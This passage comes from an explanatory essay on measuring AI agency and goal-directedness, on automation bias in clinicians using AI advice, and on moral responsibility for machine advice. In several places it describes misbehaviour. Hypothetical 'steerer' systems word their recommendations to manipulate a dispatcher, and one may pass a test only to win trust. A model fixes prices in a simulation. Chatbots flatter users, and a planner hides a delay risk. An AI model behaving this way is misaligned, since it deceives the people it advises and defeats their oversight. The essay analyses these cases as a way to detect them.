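| Steerer | Prints "van", van leaves, 600 | Prints "ferry", van leaves, 600 |

With an ordinary dispatcher, nobody could tell the two systems apart. The contrary dispatcher separates them by changing what the words do without changing which vehicle is best. The steerer adapts to this change, so it counts as an agent that aims at the delivery. The reporter doesn't, but it would print "ferry" if the van's price rose to 800, because the van would then score 100. Like the critic, it may count as an agent that aims at a correct answer.

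This example applies Kenton and colleagues' definition, but they did not run it as an experiment. The dispatcher could also be a person, such as a manager who distrusts the software and always does the opposite of what it recommends. A steerer will then recommend one option to get the other chosen. The planner that proposed the van without mentioning the risk of delay was a more realistic example of a steerer.

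Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a supervisor or a fault replaces a system's chosen action with another. They showed that the result depends on the learning method. Some methods learn the value of the action actually carried out, then choose the best action as if nobody would interfere. At the hospital, such a method would learn that vans score 600 and would keep printing "van". Methods that adjust the whole policy to maximize total reward would learn to print "ferry". Langlois and Everitt saw an advantage in the methods that ignore interference, because a system trained with them has no incentive to get around its supervisor. But such a system also won't learn to avoid damaging itself.

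### What the test cannot detect

The contrary dispatcher cannot distinguish a reporter from a steerer that doesn't know about the mix-up, because both will print "van". It also cannot identify a steerer that recognises the test and prints "van" so that people will trust it later.

The test also covers only one way of influencing people. A system might name the best vehicle honestly but choose its explanation to make the manager rely more on the system. To detect that, a tester would have to change how managers respond to explanations and see whether the system's explanations change.

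Printing "ferry" isn't evidence of bad intentions either. If the staff couldn't fix the codes before the evening, they would want the software to print "ferry" rather than "van". The test shows that the system chooses its words for their effect, but someone still has to judge whether that effect is welcome.

Finally, a system might have memorised what to do about this particular mix-up. To guard against this, testers can try many different changes, including ones the system can't have met before. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about systems that do well under a large family of changes when told which change is in force. An observer who knows such a system's goal can work out an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices alone.

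The method is to find the point where the system switches from one option to another. Suppose an auditor knows the ranker's formula and prices but not its probabilities. As the auditor slowly raises V, the ranker switches from the van to the helicopter at about 6,667. The two options must have equal scores there, so the ranker must be using probabilities of punctuality that differ by 600 / 6,667 = 0.09.

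This works only if the auditor knows the goal. A ranker with V fixed at 7,000 and a difference of 0.09 values the helicopter's extra punctuality at 630, as does a ranker with V fixed at 9,000 and a difference of 0.07. Both will therefore choose the helicopter over the van at exactly the same prices. The theorem also doesn't show that the system stores a causal model internally. It assumes that the system's decision doesn't change the conditions that determine its score, so it fits the choice of a vehicle better than the choice of words to influence a dispatcher.

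### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device follows rules that link inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses outputs that serve a goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all possible agents, and D is the same average over all possible devices. In the most general version, an explanation L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler explanations count for more. For example, if one goal and one set of rules both predict the behaviour perfectly, but the goal takes 30 bits to describe and the rules take 40, the odds are 2¹⁰ to 1 in favour of an agent.

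The researchers tested a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went in circles or turned at each wall, the calculation classified it as a device. When it went straight to one balloon, the calculation gave odds of more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was so hard to find by simple reactions. A triangle that switched goals halfway was classified as a device until the researchers allowed agents to change goals.

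That last result shows that the classification depends heavily on which explanations the observer considers, since an agent can look like a device if its goal isn't on the list. Kenton and colleagues raise two other objections. First, when a system has very few possible outputs, attributing a goal to it can't make the description of its behaviour much shorter. A single choice among three vehicles, for example, takes less than two bits to write down. Second, the calculation uses only what the system did, so it may classify something as an agent when its behaviour is good by accident.

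For the same reason, the calculation can't distinguish the ranker from a list that gives the same recommendation for every V. The difference appears only when a price changes and the list stays the same, so someone has to change a price before the calculation can use the new behaviour.

### Goal-directedness as a number

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

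The prediction must allow for agents that make mistakes. If U is the goal, expressed as a number to be maximised, the model predicts decision d in situation s with probability

π(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

where the sum covers every available decision d′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the model predicts random choices, and as β grows it predicts the best option more and more confidently. For a single decision with n options, the score is

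goal-directedness = max over β of E[log π(d | s) − log(1/n)]

The average is over the system's actual behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness because the model uses the most random behaviour possible at each level of success, which avoids any other assumptions about the system.

Their example is another mouse, which smells the cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also predicts 80 per cent, which gives an average log probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

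A system scores zero for a goal it can't affect, so the ranker's goal-directedness towards the delivery is zero if nobody reads its screen. If a programmer connects the ranker to the booking system and it always picks the best of the three vehicles, it scores log 3 ≈ 1.10, although its ranking code hasn't changed.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system scores as highly for reliably getting the worst result as for reliably getting the best. If the dispatcher were always contrary and the only words available were "van" and "ferry", the reporter and the steerer would both score 0.69 for the delivery. One remedy they suggest is to make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

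Another remedy is to vary the situation. Suppose the dispatcher is ordinary on half the days and contrary on the other half, and both systems know which kind of day it is. The table shows their scores for two possible goals.

| System | The best vehicle leaves | The output names the best vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 0 | 0.69 |
| Steerer | 0.69 | 0 |

The reporter always prints "van", so the van leaves on only half the days, no better than chance. The steerer gets the van to leave every day but names it on only half of them. The score now distinguishes their goals, as Kenton and colleagues' test did.

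The second column needs care because any system with consistent outputs can look perfectly goal-directed if the "goal" is to produce those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. Naming the best vehicle is a meaningful goal only if the best vehicle sometimes changes and the reporter's answer changes with it.

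The researchers tested programs on a small grid with a cliff. As they made a program's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. An optimal program's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when they enlarged the target from one square to four, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. A planner that achieves something easy may therefore have been pursuing it or may have been lucky.

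The method requires running different policies in the system's environment, which may take too much computation for complicated ones. It can also miss a goal that nobody thought to measure. It covers behaviour only in the situations measured, so a system with a low score may still pursue the goal strongly in other situations.

### What language models do when an action stops working

These measures are hard to apply to a large language model that gives advice about the real world, because researchers can't replay events in a hospital, for example, thousands of times. They can measure some of the relevant behavior, such as whether a model tries a different action when its usual one fails.

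*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports such an experiment. Before reinforcement learning, the models switched to another action after a failure about as often as a player who updates probabilities correctly would. This matched the hedging in their training data. After the researchers rewarded them for successful outcomes, the models became more decisive, switching more often when it helped and less often when it didn't.

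This worked only if the models already tried the right action sometimes. When the researchers made switching rare in the original training data, reinforcement learning made it rarer still. A model could fail the contrary-dispatcher test for the same reason. If it has almost never recommended the ferry when the van is better, rewards for good deliveries have little to reinforce, and it will look like a reporter only because it has rarely tried steering.

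Other researchers measure how long a model can keep working towards a goal someone gives it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Levine reports that the best models' time horizon on a set of software tasks rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. It doubled about every seven months over that period, and more quickly towards the end.

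Levine treats this measure as a way to track agency while we lack a definition. It shows that models can pursue an assigned goal through many steps and setbacks, which a planner limited to one reply cannot do. But it doesn't show what a model would aim at without instructions, or whether the model chooses its advice for the effect on the reader. A model could have a long time horizon and still be a reporter when someone asks it for a recommendation.

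### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no test can settle whether a system is an agent until an observer has made certain choices. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on one of the observer's choices, and they call the four choices a reference frame.

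All four choices arise with the ranker. The boundary could enclose only the program, or also the staff who follow it or the programmer who updates it. Whether the ranker or the manager is the source of a booking depends on which causes the model includes. The ranker's goal could be a good delivery, a correct answer or printing the word "van", much as a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting 20 degrees. Its output changes with new prices but its formula stays the same, so the observer has to decide which kind of change counts as adapting.

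Kenton and colleagues accept that the result of their test depends on which variables the modeller includes. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives a correct reading. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is its goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the reading instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that a modeller can represent the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the test identifies an agent only in the version that has them.

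These choices are less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues claim. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a driver who wants to know whether the van will arrive by evening has a good reason to measure its speed relative to the road. Similarly, a hospital that wants to know whether its software manipulates the staff should draw the boundary between the software and the staff, and check whether what the software says changes with how people react. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain a system, but they leave open how to do this. Their argument is philosophical and doesn't include a formal definition or proof.

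### How the tests disagree about the ranker

The tests can give different results even when everyone agrees on the boundary. Suppose V is 1,000, the dispatcher is ordinary, and describing each program below as a device takes about as many bits as describing it as an agent. The boundary encloses only the program, and the goal being tested for is the delivery.

| System | Probability that it is an agent | Goal-directedness | Would it adapt if the codes were swapped? |
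|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker that nobody reads | About 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Same ranker, connected to bookings | About 0.5 | 1.10 | No |
| Steerer, connected to bookings | About 0.5 | 1.10 | Yes |

Connecting the ranker to bookings changes only its goal-directedness. This is the "one line" Yudkowsky described, and Orseau and colleagues' calculation doesn't detect it because the ranker's outputs stay the same. Replacing the ranker with the steerer changes only the last column, because the two systems behave identically until someone swaps the codes. A program that always prints "van" would also score 1.10 here, since the van happens to be the best choice.

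None of the columns shows whether following the system's advice would be safe. The goal-directedness score partly reflects how powerful a search is, because its maximum grows with the number of options. A planner that always finds the best of 2¹⁰⁰ possible plans could score log 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 69. But while its plans sit unread in a drawer, it scores zero for anything outside the drawer, however good or dangerous the plans are. If people started following them, that score could rise to 69.

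## Advice that people carry out

At the hospital, the clerk reads "van" on the ranker's screen and books a van. If the clerk would have booked it even with a storm warning, the recommendation has the same effect as if the ranker had sent the booking itself. But if the clerk would have noticed the warning and called the helicopter instead, a bad recommendation would not have been carried out.

### Ten levels and four stages

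*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It describes ten levels of automation, each of which divides the work differently between a person and a computer. The table applies these levels to the hospital.

| Level | Division of work | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and the computer carries it out | The clerk types "van" and the dispatcher books it |
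| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The screen lists van, ferry and helicopter |
| 3 | It also suggests one, which the person need not follow | The list has "van" in bold |
| 4 | It selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The screen shows only "van" |
| 5 | It carries out its selection if the person approves | The clerk clicks "approve" |
| 6 | It tells the person in time to stop the action | The van leaves in ten minutes unless the clerk cancels |
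| 7 | It does the whole job and always reports afterwards | The clerk gets a message once the van has left |
| 8 | It reports only if the person asks | The clerk can look the booking up in a log |
| 9 | It determines whether to report | The clerk hears only about bookings that the program flags |
| 10 | It also determines whether to do the job at all | The program may send nothing and tell nobody |

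The scale ranks systems by how much the computer decides, not by whether it acts. The computer already acts at level 1, but at level 4 it decides more and leaves the action to the clerk. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal when the clerk is away, because the van then leaves only at level 6.

A single scale of automation can't describe a system that does one part of a job alone and leaves another entirely to people. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees. In medicine, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms (information acquisition), combine them into a diagnosis (information analysis), recommend a treatment (decision selection) and run the pump that delivers the drug (action implementation). A computer could make the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment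 to a doctor, or the reverse.

These stages only partly match describing, simulating, selecting and acting:

| Stage | Nearest operation | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | None | Reading a road sensor lists no options and predicts nothing |
| Information analysis | Simulating | It includes working out what is already true, such as whether the bridge is closed |
| Decision selection | Describing and selecting | It combines listing the options with ranking them |
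| Action implementation | Acting | It needs no readiness to correct the action, which Frankfurt required |

Automating the listing of options can have different effects from automating their ranking. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people did worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. When the computer took over choosing among the options, people had less work and understood the situation better, though performance improved only slightly.

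### When the automation stops

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared more automated systems with less automated ones. It used a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improves as automation increases, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no consistent trend. More automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked (average correlation 0.51), but tended to worsen it when the automation failed and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34).

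The contrast was sharper in six experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped to choose an action. The correlations in these experiments were 0.68 and −0.90. One explanation is that people who choose for themselves stay familiar with the situation and can take over more easily. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks.

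Most of the 18 experiments also used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, doubt that models of this kind describe what people do in complex working systems. A complete breakdown is also easier to notice than bad advice, because a clerk can see that the ranker's screen is blank but can't tell by looking at the word "van" whether it is right.

### Following good advice and bad

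We can learn little about whether people check recommendations from the share they accept. Suppose three clerks use the ranker, which is right on 95 days out of 100. A clerk who rejects a good recommendation makes a bad booking, and one who rejects a bad recommendation makes a good booking.

| Clerk | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Total followed | Bad bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
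| Accepts everything | 95 of 95 | 5 of 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Checks, with a few mistakes | 93 of 95 | 1 of 5 | 94 | 3 |
| Rejects six at random | 89.3 of 95 | 4.7 of 5 | 94 | 10.4 |

The last two clerks follow the ranker equally often, but one makes more than three times as many bad bookings as the other. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which recommendations were wrong.

Experimenters can test whether people follow wrong advice by supplying it on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists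 and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. There was no real AI product, so the study measured how people respond to what they think is a machine's advice.

Other studies have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI system's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the feedback was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If the system is right with probability r, the average change is

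13.4r − 4.8(1 − r)

This is positive whenever r is above about 0.26. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, so for them r would have to be above about 0.42. By this calculation, even a system that is wrong more often than right could improve average accuracy. However, the calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a much less reliable system and that every mistake is equally serious.

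Doctors who have studied AI can still be misled by its errors. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did. According to NEJM Clinician, doctors given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem without removing it.

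A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as a program may not have followed its advice, since a misleading case can lead both to the same error. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) estimated how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic program ran in every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the program was wrong, doctors agreed with it 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8 per cent of the time if they couldn't.

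Seeing the suggestion may therefore account for only 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and the study was too small to rule out chance even for those. Overall, the program raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the program.

Ordinary practice also shows less sign of copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers compared notes by doctors whose patients had used a chatbot beforehand with notes by other doctors. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than guessing, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot.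 It doesn't show that they checked its advice, because the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored it or if it usually agreed with them.

### One answer, a ranked list or a forecast

How a system presents its advice can affect how readily people follow it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI, while the others saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats, with any mistakes left in. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct.

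| Format | Agreed when GPT-4 was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

For the list, the table counts agreement with the first diagnosis. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would explain.

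The ranked list seems to have discouraged people from considering alternatives. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those seven the correct one was further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. They also suggest that written reasoning gives a radiologist something to check.

But GPT-4's accuracy also differed between formats. It was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, in 75 per cent when it gave one diagnosis, and in 65 per cent with the first item on its list. The radiologists were therefore judging different mistakes, and those on the list may have been more tempting to accept. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant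 advantage. They point out that this also removed the cases in which the AI made the most difference.

A system could also show predictions and leave the ranking to the reader, as the hospital's forecaster does. This guards against a bad standard but not against a bad world model. If the ranker has the wrong value for V, its screen may show "van" when the helicopter would be better. A clerk who sees the prices and probabilities can still choose the helicopter. But if fog has grounded the helicopter and the table still gives it 0.99, the forecaster will mislead the clerk too.

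The medical experiments don't test this difference well, because a diagnosis identifies what is wrong with the patient and doesn't choose a treatment, so it belongs to the information analysis stage of the four-stage scheme. These studies therefore show how readily people believe a machine. We know less about how readily they adopt its plans. The closest evidence comes from the six experiments in the meta-analysis, in which help with choosing improved routine performance but may have left people less able to cope when the system broke down.

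### Sound advice that goes unused

People also reject correct advice. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists gave a different answer in 6 to 25 per cent of the cases where GPT-4 was correct. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have done better on the experiment's cases by always copying it.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues had found a similar gap in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave diagnostic cases to 50 doctors, half of whom could use a language model as well as their usual reference sources. The doctors with the model did not score significantly higher than the others, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have dismissed a good answer, and others may never have seen one, because a model's output depends on what the user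 asks.

These results don't show that hospitals should remove the person. In such experiments, the model receives a case description that contains all the relevant facts. A working clerk may also know that the van's driver has just gone home ill, or that the town's clinic closes early on Fridays. If the ranker doesn't have those facts, the clerk can improve on its advice, even if the ranker is better at weighing the facts it has. A clerk who knows nothing extra and can't tell good recommendations from bad ones will usually make things worse by overruling a ranker that is right 95 times out of 100.

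### Whether the person and the system form one agent

The ranker can identify the best vehicle but can't book it. The clerk does the booking and may not know which vehicle is best, so perhaps the agent is the two of them together.

One way to analyse agency is to divide it into four parts: goals, awareness of the situation, and the abilities to plan and to carry plans out. Different parties can supply different parts. When a company hires management consultants, they study its situation and recommend a plan, but the company has its own goals and its own staff to carry out decisions. Someone who describes a problem to a coach gets help only with planning. A web designer both plans and builds a site, but may never learn why the client wanted it.

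If the hospital sets V and checks the ranker's probabilities, its position is like that of the consultants' client. But if the software company sets V and supplies the probabilities, and the clerk books whatever appears, the staff contribute only the ability to carry out plans, which are chosen by the company's standard.

Consultants may also have their own goals, such as selling more consulting, and a planning system could have hidden aims too. But it is possible to plan for a goal without sharing it, as people do when they work out how a burglar would break into their house.

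Dividing a system into parts doesn't settle whether the parts together form an agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an agent has states that represent how things are and states that specify how things should be, and can act on both when the two don't match. A group is an agent if it meets these conditions as a group, which requires its views to be reasonably consistent.

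Consistency is harder for groups than for individuals. Suppose three people at the hospital agree that they should book the helicopter if and only if the town needs the vaccines tonight and the van is too unreliable.

| | Needed tonight? | Van too unreliable? | Book the helicopter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pharmacist | Yes | No | No |
| Accountant | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

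Each person is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for booking the helicopter and a majority votes against booking it. List and Pettit argue that a group therefore can't always settle each question by majority vote and remain rational. It needs a procedure for forming its views as a whole, such as voting on the reasons and then accepting whatever follows.

A clerk and a ranker can be inconsistent in a similar way. If the ranker uses 1,000 for V, the value of the delivery, and the clerk thinks it should be 10,000, the van goes on busy days and the helicopter goes when the clerk has time to object. The pair has no single standard and no procedure for reaching one, so it is a poor candidate for an agent under List and Pettit's conditions.

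The hospital is a better candidate for agency if it sets V, records why staff overrule the ranker, and corrects the table after late deliveries. The ranker then helps the hospital form its views, as a thermometer on a ward does, without needing any views of its own.

### When the clerk has a real choice

Even if the hospital as a whole is the agent, the clerk may still be making a choice. Frankfurt's coasting driver controls the car without touching the wheel because he is ready to intervene. A clerk who never overrules the ranker could control the booking in the same way, but only if they would stop a bad one.

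Checking recommendations takes time. Suppose the clerk receives 120 in an eight-hour shift, or one every four minutes, and a proper check of the roads, weather and vehicles takes ten minutes. The clerk can check at most 48, so the other 60 per cent go through unexamined. A ten-minute period for cancelling a booking doesn't help if the clerk is still checking earlier recommendations. Using the advice can also add time. In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, consultations with the program took 10.7 per cent longer.

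The clerk also needs information that could reveal a mistake, such as the ranker's predictions, its value for V, or a separate report on the roads. Rereading the table that the ranker used will not show that the table is out of date. Written reasons can help only if the clerk knows enough to judge them and they reflect how the system reached its answer.

The clerk must have another option and know about it. They may never think of an option that isn't on the screen. If the recommendation arrives after the last ferry has sailed and someone else has taken the helicopter, the clerk can only accept the van or cancel the delivery.

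Finally, the clerk needs the authority to refuse. A hospital can formally grant this authority and still undermine it, for instance if accepting takes one click but refusing takes a form and a call to a supervisor. Managers can also undermine it by questioning every refusal while never asking about an acceptance that went wrong.

A record with no refusals doesn't show whether these conditions hold, because a careful clerk would also have accepted every recommendation if all of them were good. To find out, the hospital could add some wrong recommendations, with a safeguard to stop any resulting bookings, and count how many the clerk catches. It would also have to count how many good ones the clerk rejects, or a clerk who refused everything would get a perfect score. A handful of planted mistakes would not be enough, because a clerk who notices only one mistake in five still has about a two-in-three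 chance of catching at least one of five.

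## Moral responsibility when a machine advises

Suppose the ranker recommends the van, the clerk books it, and the vaccines arrive a day late because the bridge to the town is shut. A patient who needed a dose that evening falls seriously ill. Someone might say that the ranker is an agent, that it caused the harm, or that it is to blame. One of these claims can be true while another is false, though people often treat them as the same claim.

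A landslide can cause harm without being an agent. A two-year-old who opens a gate to fetch a ball is an agent. If opening the gate lets a dog run into the road and causes an accident, nobody should blame the child. A person can also deserve blame without causing harm. A manager who ignores a warning about a bridge and sends a van across it has done wrong even if the van gets across safely.

Blame for the late delivery requires more than having caused it. The ranker is certainly a cause, because the clerk would have booked the helicopter if the screen had shown "helicopter". The shut bridge is a cause in the same sense, and so is whoever failed to update the table.

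### What blame requires

Aristotle held that we don't blame people for what they do under force or in ignorance of the facts. Most modern accounts still require control and knowledge, and add a capacity to respond to moral reasons. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divide that capacity into receptivity and reactivity. Receptivity is recognising reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. Reactivity is acting on them, and the requirement is weaker because the agent need only be able to act on some sufficient reason to do otherwise.

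The ranker does badly on all three conditions. It controls which word appears on the screen but not whether a vehicle leaves. It stores a probability of 0.90 for the van but no information about patients. If somebody listed a stolen van in its table at no cost, it would rank that van first, regardless of what anyone said about theft.

A chatbot is harder to dismiss as a candidate for moral responsibility, because one that revises its argument until the manager agrees has some control over the booking. It can describe what a missed dose does to a patient, so it has the relevant information, though philosophers disagree about whether it *knows* it. It would usually object to the stolen van and explain why, which looks like receptivity. Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in a simulated business after describing price-fixing as unethical, which looks like a failure of reactivity. But people also do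 things they have called wrong, and we blame them for it.

Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out a language model being morally responsible. It is unclear whether the model responds to moral reasons or only reproduces how people write about them. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process behind a choice be the agent's own. People make that process their own by coming to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. A model's statement that it takes full responsibility is weak evidence that it sees itself this way, because its developers could quickly train it to say the opposite.

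### Accountable without being responsible

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a way round these doubts in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. They count such an agent as a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind or feelings.

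They then separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an evil if it is the source, but responsible only if it also has the mental states that make blame appropriate. They draw a comparison with a search-and-rescue dog, which we can identify as the source of a good deed without supposing that it understands morality. If an accountable program does harm, the remedies are to modify, disconnect or delete it.

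The hospital's ranker fails Floridi and Sanders's test because its rules never change. A version that ran all day and revised its probabilities after each delivery might pass, but only for an observer who can't see its code. They hold that agency depends on a "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer attends to. A programmer who can read the updating rule sees a program following fixed instructions, so the same software could be a moral agent for the clerk but not for the programmer.

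Deborah Johnson replied in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) that computers belong in moral evaluation because designers build purposes into them, but that they have no intentions to act of their own. Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that moral agency requires consciousness, since it is pointless to praise or punish something that experiences nothing. Another worry is that calling the software accountable lets the people behind it avoid blame.

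Floridi and Sanders's scheme adds little for the ranker, since hospitals already withdraw faulty pumps without calling them moral agents. It is more useful for a chatbot whose bad advice nobody can trace to a line of code, because it lets people say that the advice was wrong, and stop it, before finding a culprit. The word "accountable" is misleading, though, because it ordinarily means having to explain oneself to others, which the dog can't do.

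### Do language models have the right kind of agency?

In recent work, philosophers have mostly stopped looking for a single line between agents and everything else. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) describes a system by how far it pursues goals, works autonomously, affects the world directly, plans over long periods and acts for reasons. A chatbot that only advises could score high on planning and low on direct effect. Acting for reasons matters most for blame, and it is the hardest of the five to measure.

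Chai and Railton define agency by seven capacities, none of which involves responding to moral norms. They list "self-regulation in light of norms" among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. On their account, a system can therefore be an agent without being a candidate for blame. They also observe that people still set most AI systems' final goals, leaving the systems to choose sub-goals and plans. That alone wouldn't excuse a system, because a hired driver is to blame for speeding even when someone else chose the destination.

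*(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents and finds that they don't share a starting point. One uses "agent" purely as a technical term, without implying moral agency. Another argues that questions about an AI's responsibility presuppose that it can do blameworthy things. A third points out that a system can be "technically autonomous while remaining merely advisory in decisional terms". For example, an agent might spend ten hours gathering data and comparing routes without supervision, then give the manager a recommendation and leave the delivery decision to them.

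### When a human adviser shares the blame

We have a better idea of how to assign responsibility when the adviser is a person. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked who, besides the thief, must repay stolen goods. He answered that someone who ordered the theft always must, but someone who advised it must do so only if the theft probably resulted from the advice.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act usually stops us tracing harm back any further. In their example, someone drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken. As the flames are dying, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. The stranger, not the smoker, caused the forest fire, although it wouldn't have happened without the cigarette.

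Suppose the hospital hires a human transport consultant, who recommends the van. If the consultant gives the price and the one-in-ten risk of delay, and the manager accepts both, then the manager has taken a reasonable chance and the consultant isn't to blame if the van is late. But if the consultant knows that the bridge is shut and doesn't mention it, the manager still chooses freely but without good information, so the blame shifts to the consultant.

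Now suppose the vaccines have expired and the manager asks how to deliver them without anyone noticing. The consultant works out a route that avoids the inspector. The manager's choice is free, informed and wrong, and the consultant is complicit in it. The manager's guilt doesn't reduce the consultant's, because blame isn't a fixed amount divided between them.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin suggest how the factors combine. In a slightly rearranged form, their formula is

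blame for complicity = R × (B × C + S)

B is how bad the main wrong is, C is how much the helper contributed to it, and S is how far the helper shared its purpose. R is the helper's responsibility for helping, which depends on acting voluntarily and knowing what the help was for. Nobody can put exact numbers on these, but how they combine matters. A consultant who shares the manager's purpose deserves some blame even if the route was useless. If R is zero, the helper deserves no blame, however large the contribution, so a machine adviser with an R of zero could be the main cause of a disaster without being complicit in it.

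### Who answers for the machine's advice

People made most of the choices behind the ranker's advice, so they can take the place of the human consultant. Which of them should do so depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who could have known and prevented it |
|---|---|
| The software fixes V at 5,000 and doesn't show it | The designer |
| Nobody updated the table after the bridge shut | The deployer, here the hospital |
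| A manager typed in 7,000 to get the helicopter recommended | The user, who in effect wrote the advice |
| The clerk saw a flood warning and booked the van anyway | The user |

Several of these can happen at once. If the table was out of date and the clerk also ignored a warning, neither failure excuses the other.

Responsibility for a chatbot's advice is harder to assign because its designers never saw the sentence that misled the manager. But they did choose how to train it, and if they rewarded answers that users liked, they had reason to expect flattery. The van planner's failure to report delays is also a foreseeable result of rewarding the wrong thing. What developers can be expected to foresee changes over time, so being surprised by such behaviour was a better excuse in 2012 than it is in 2026.

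### The responsibility gap
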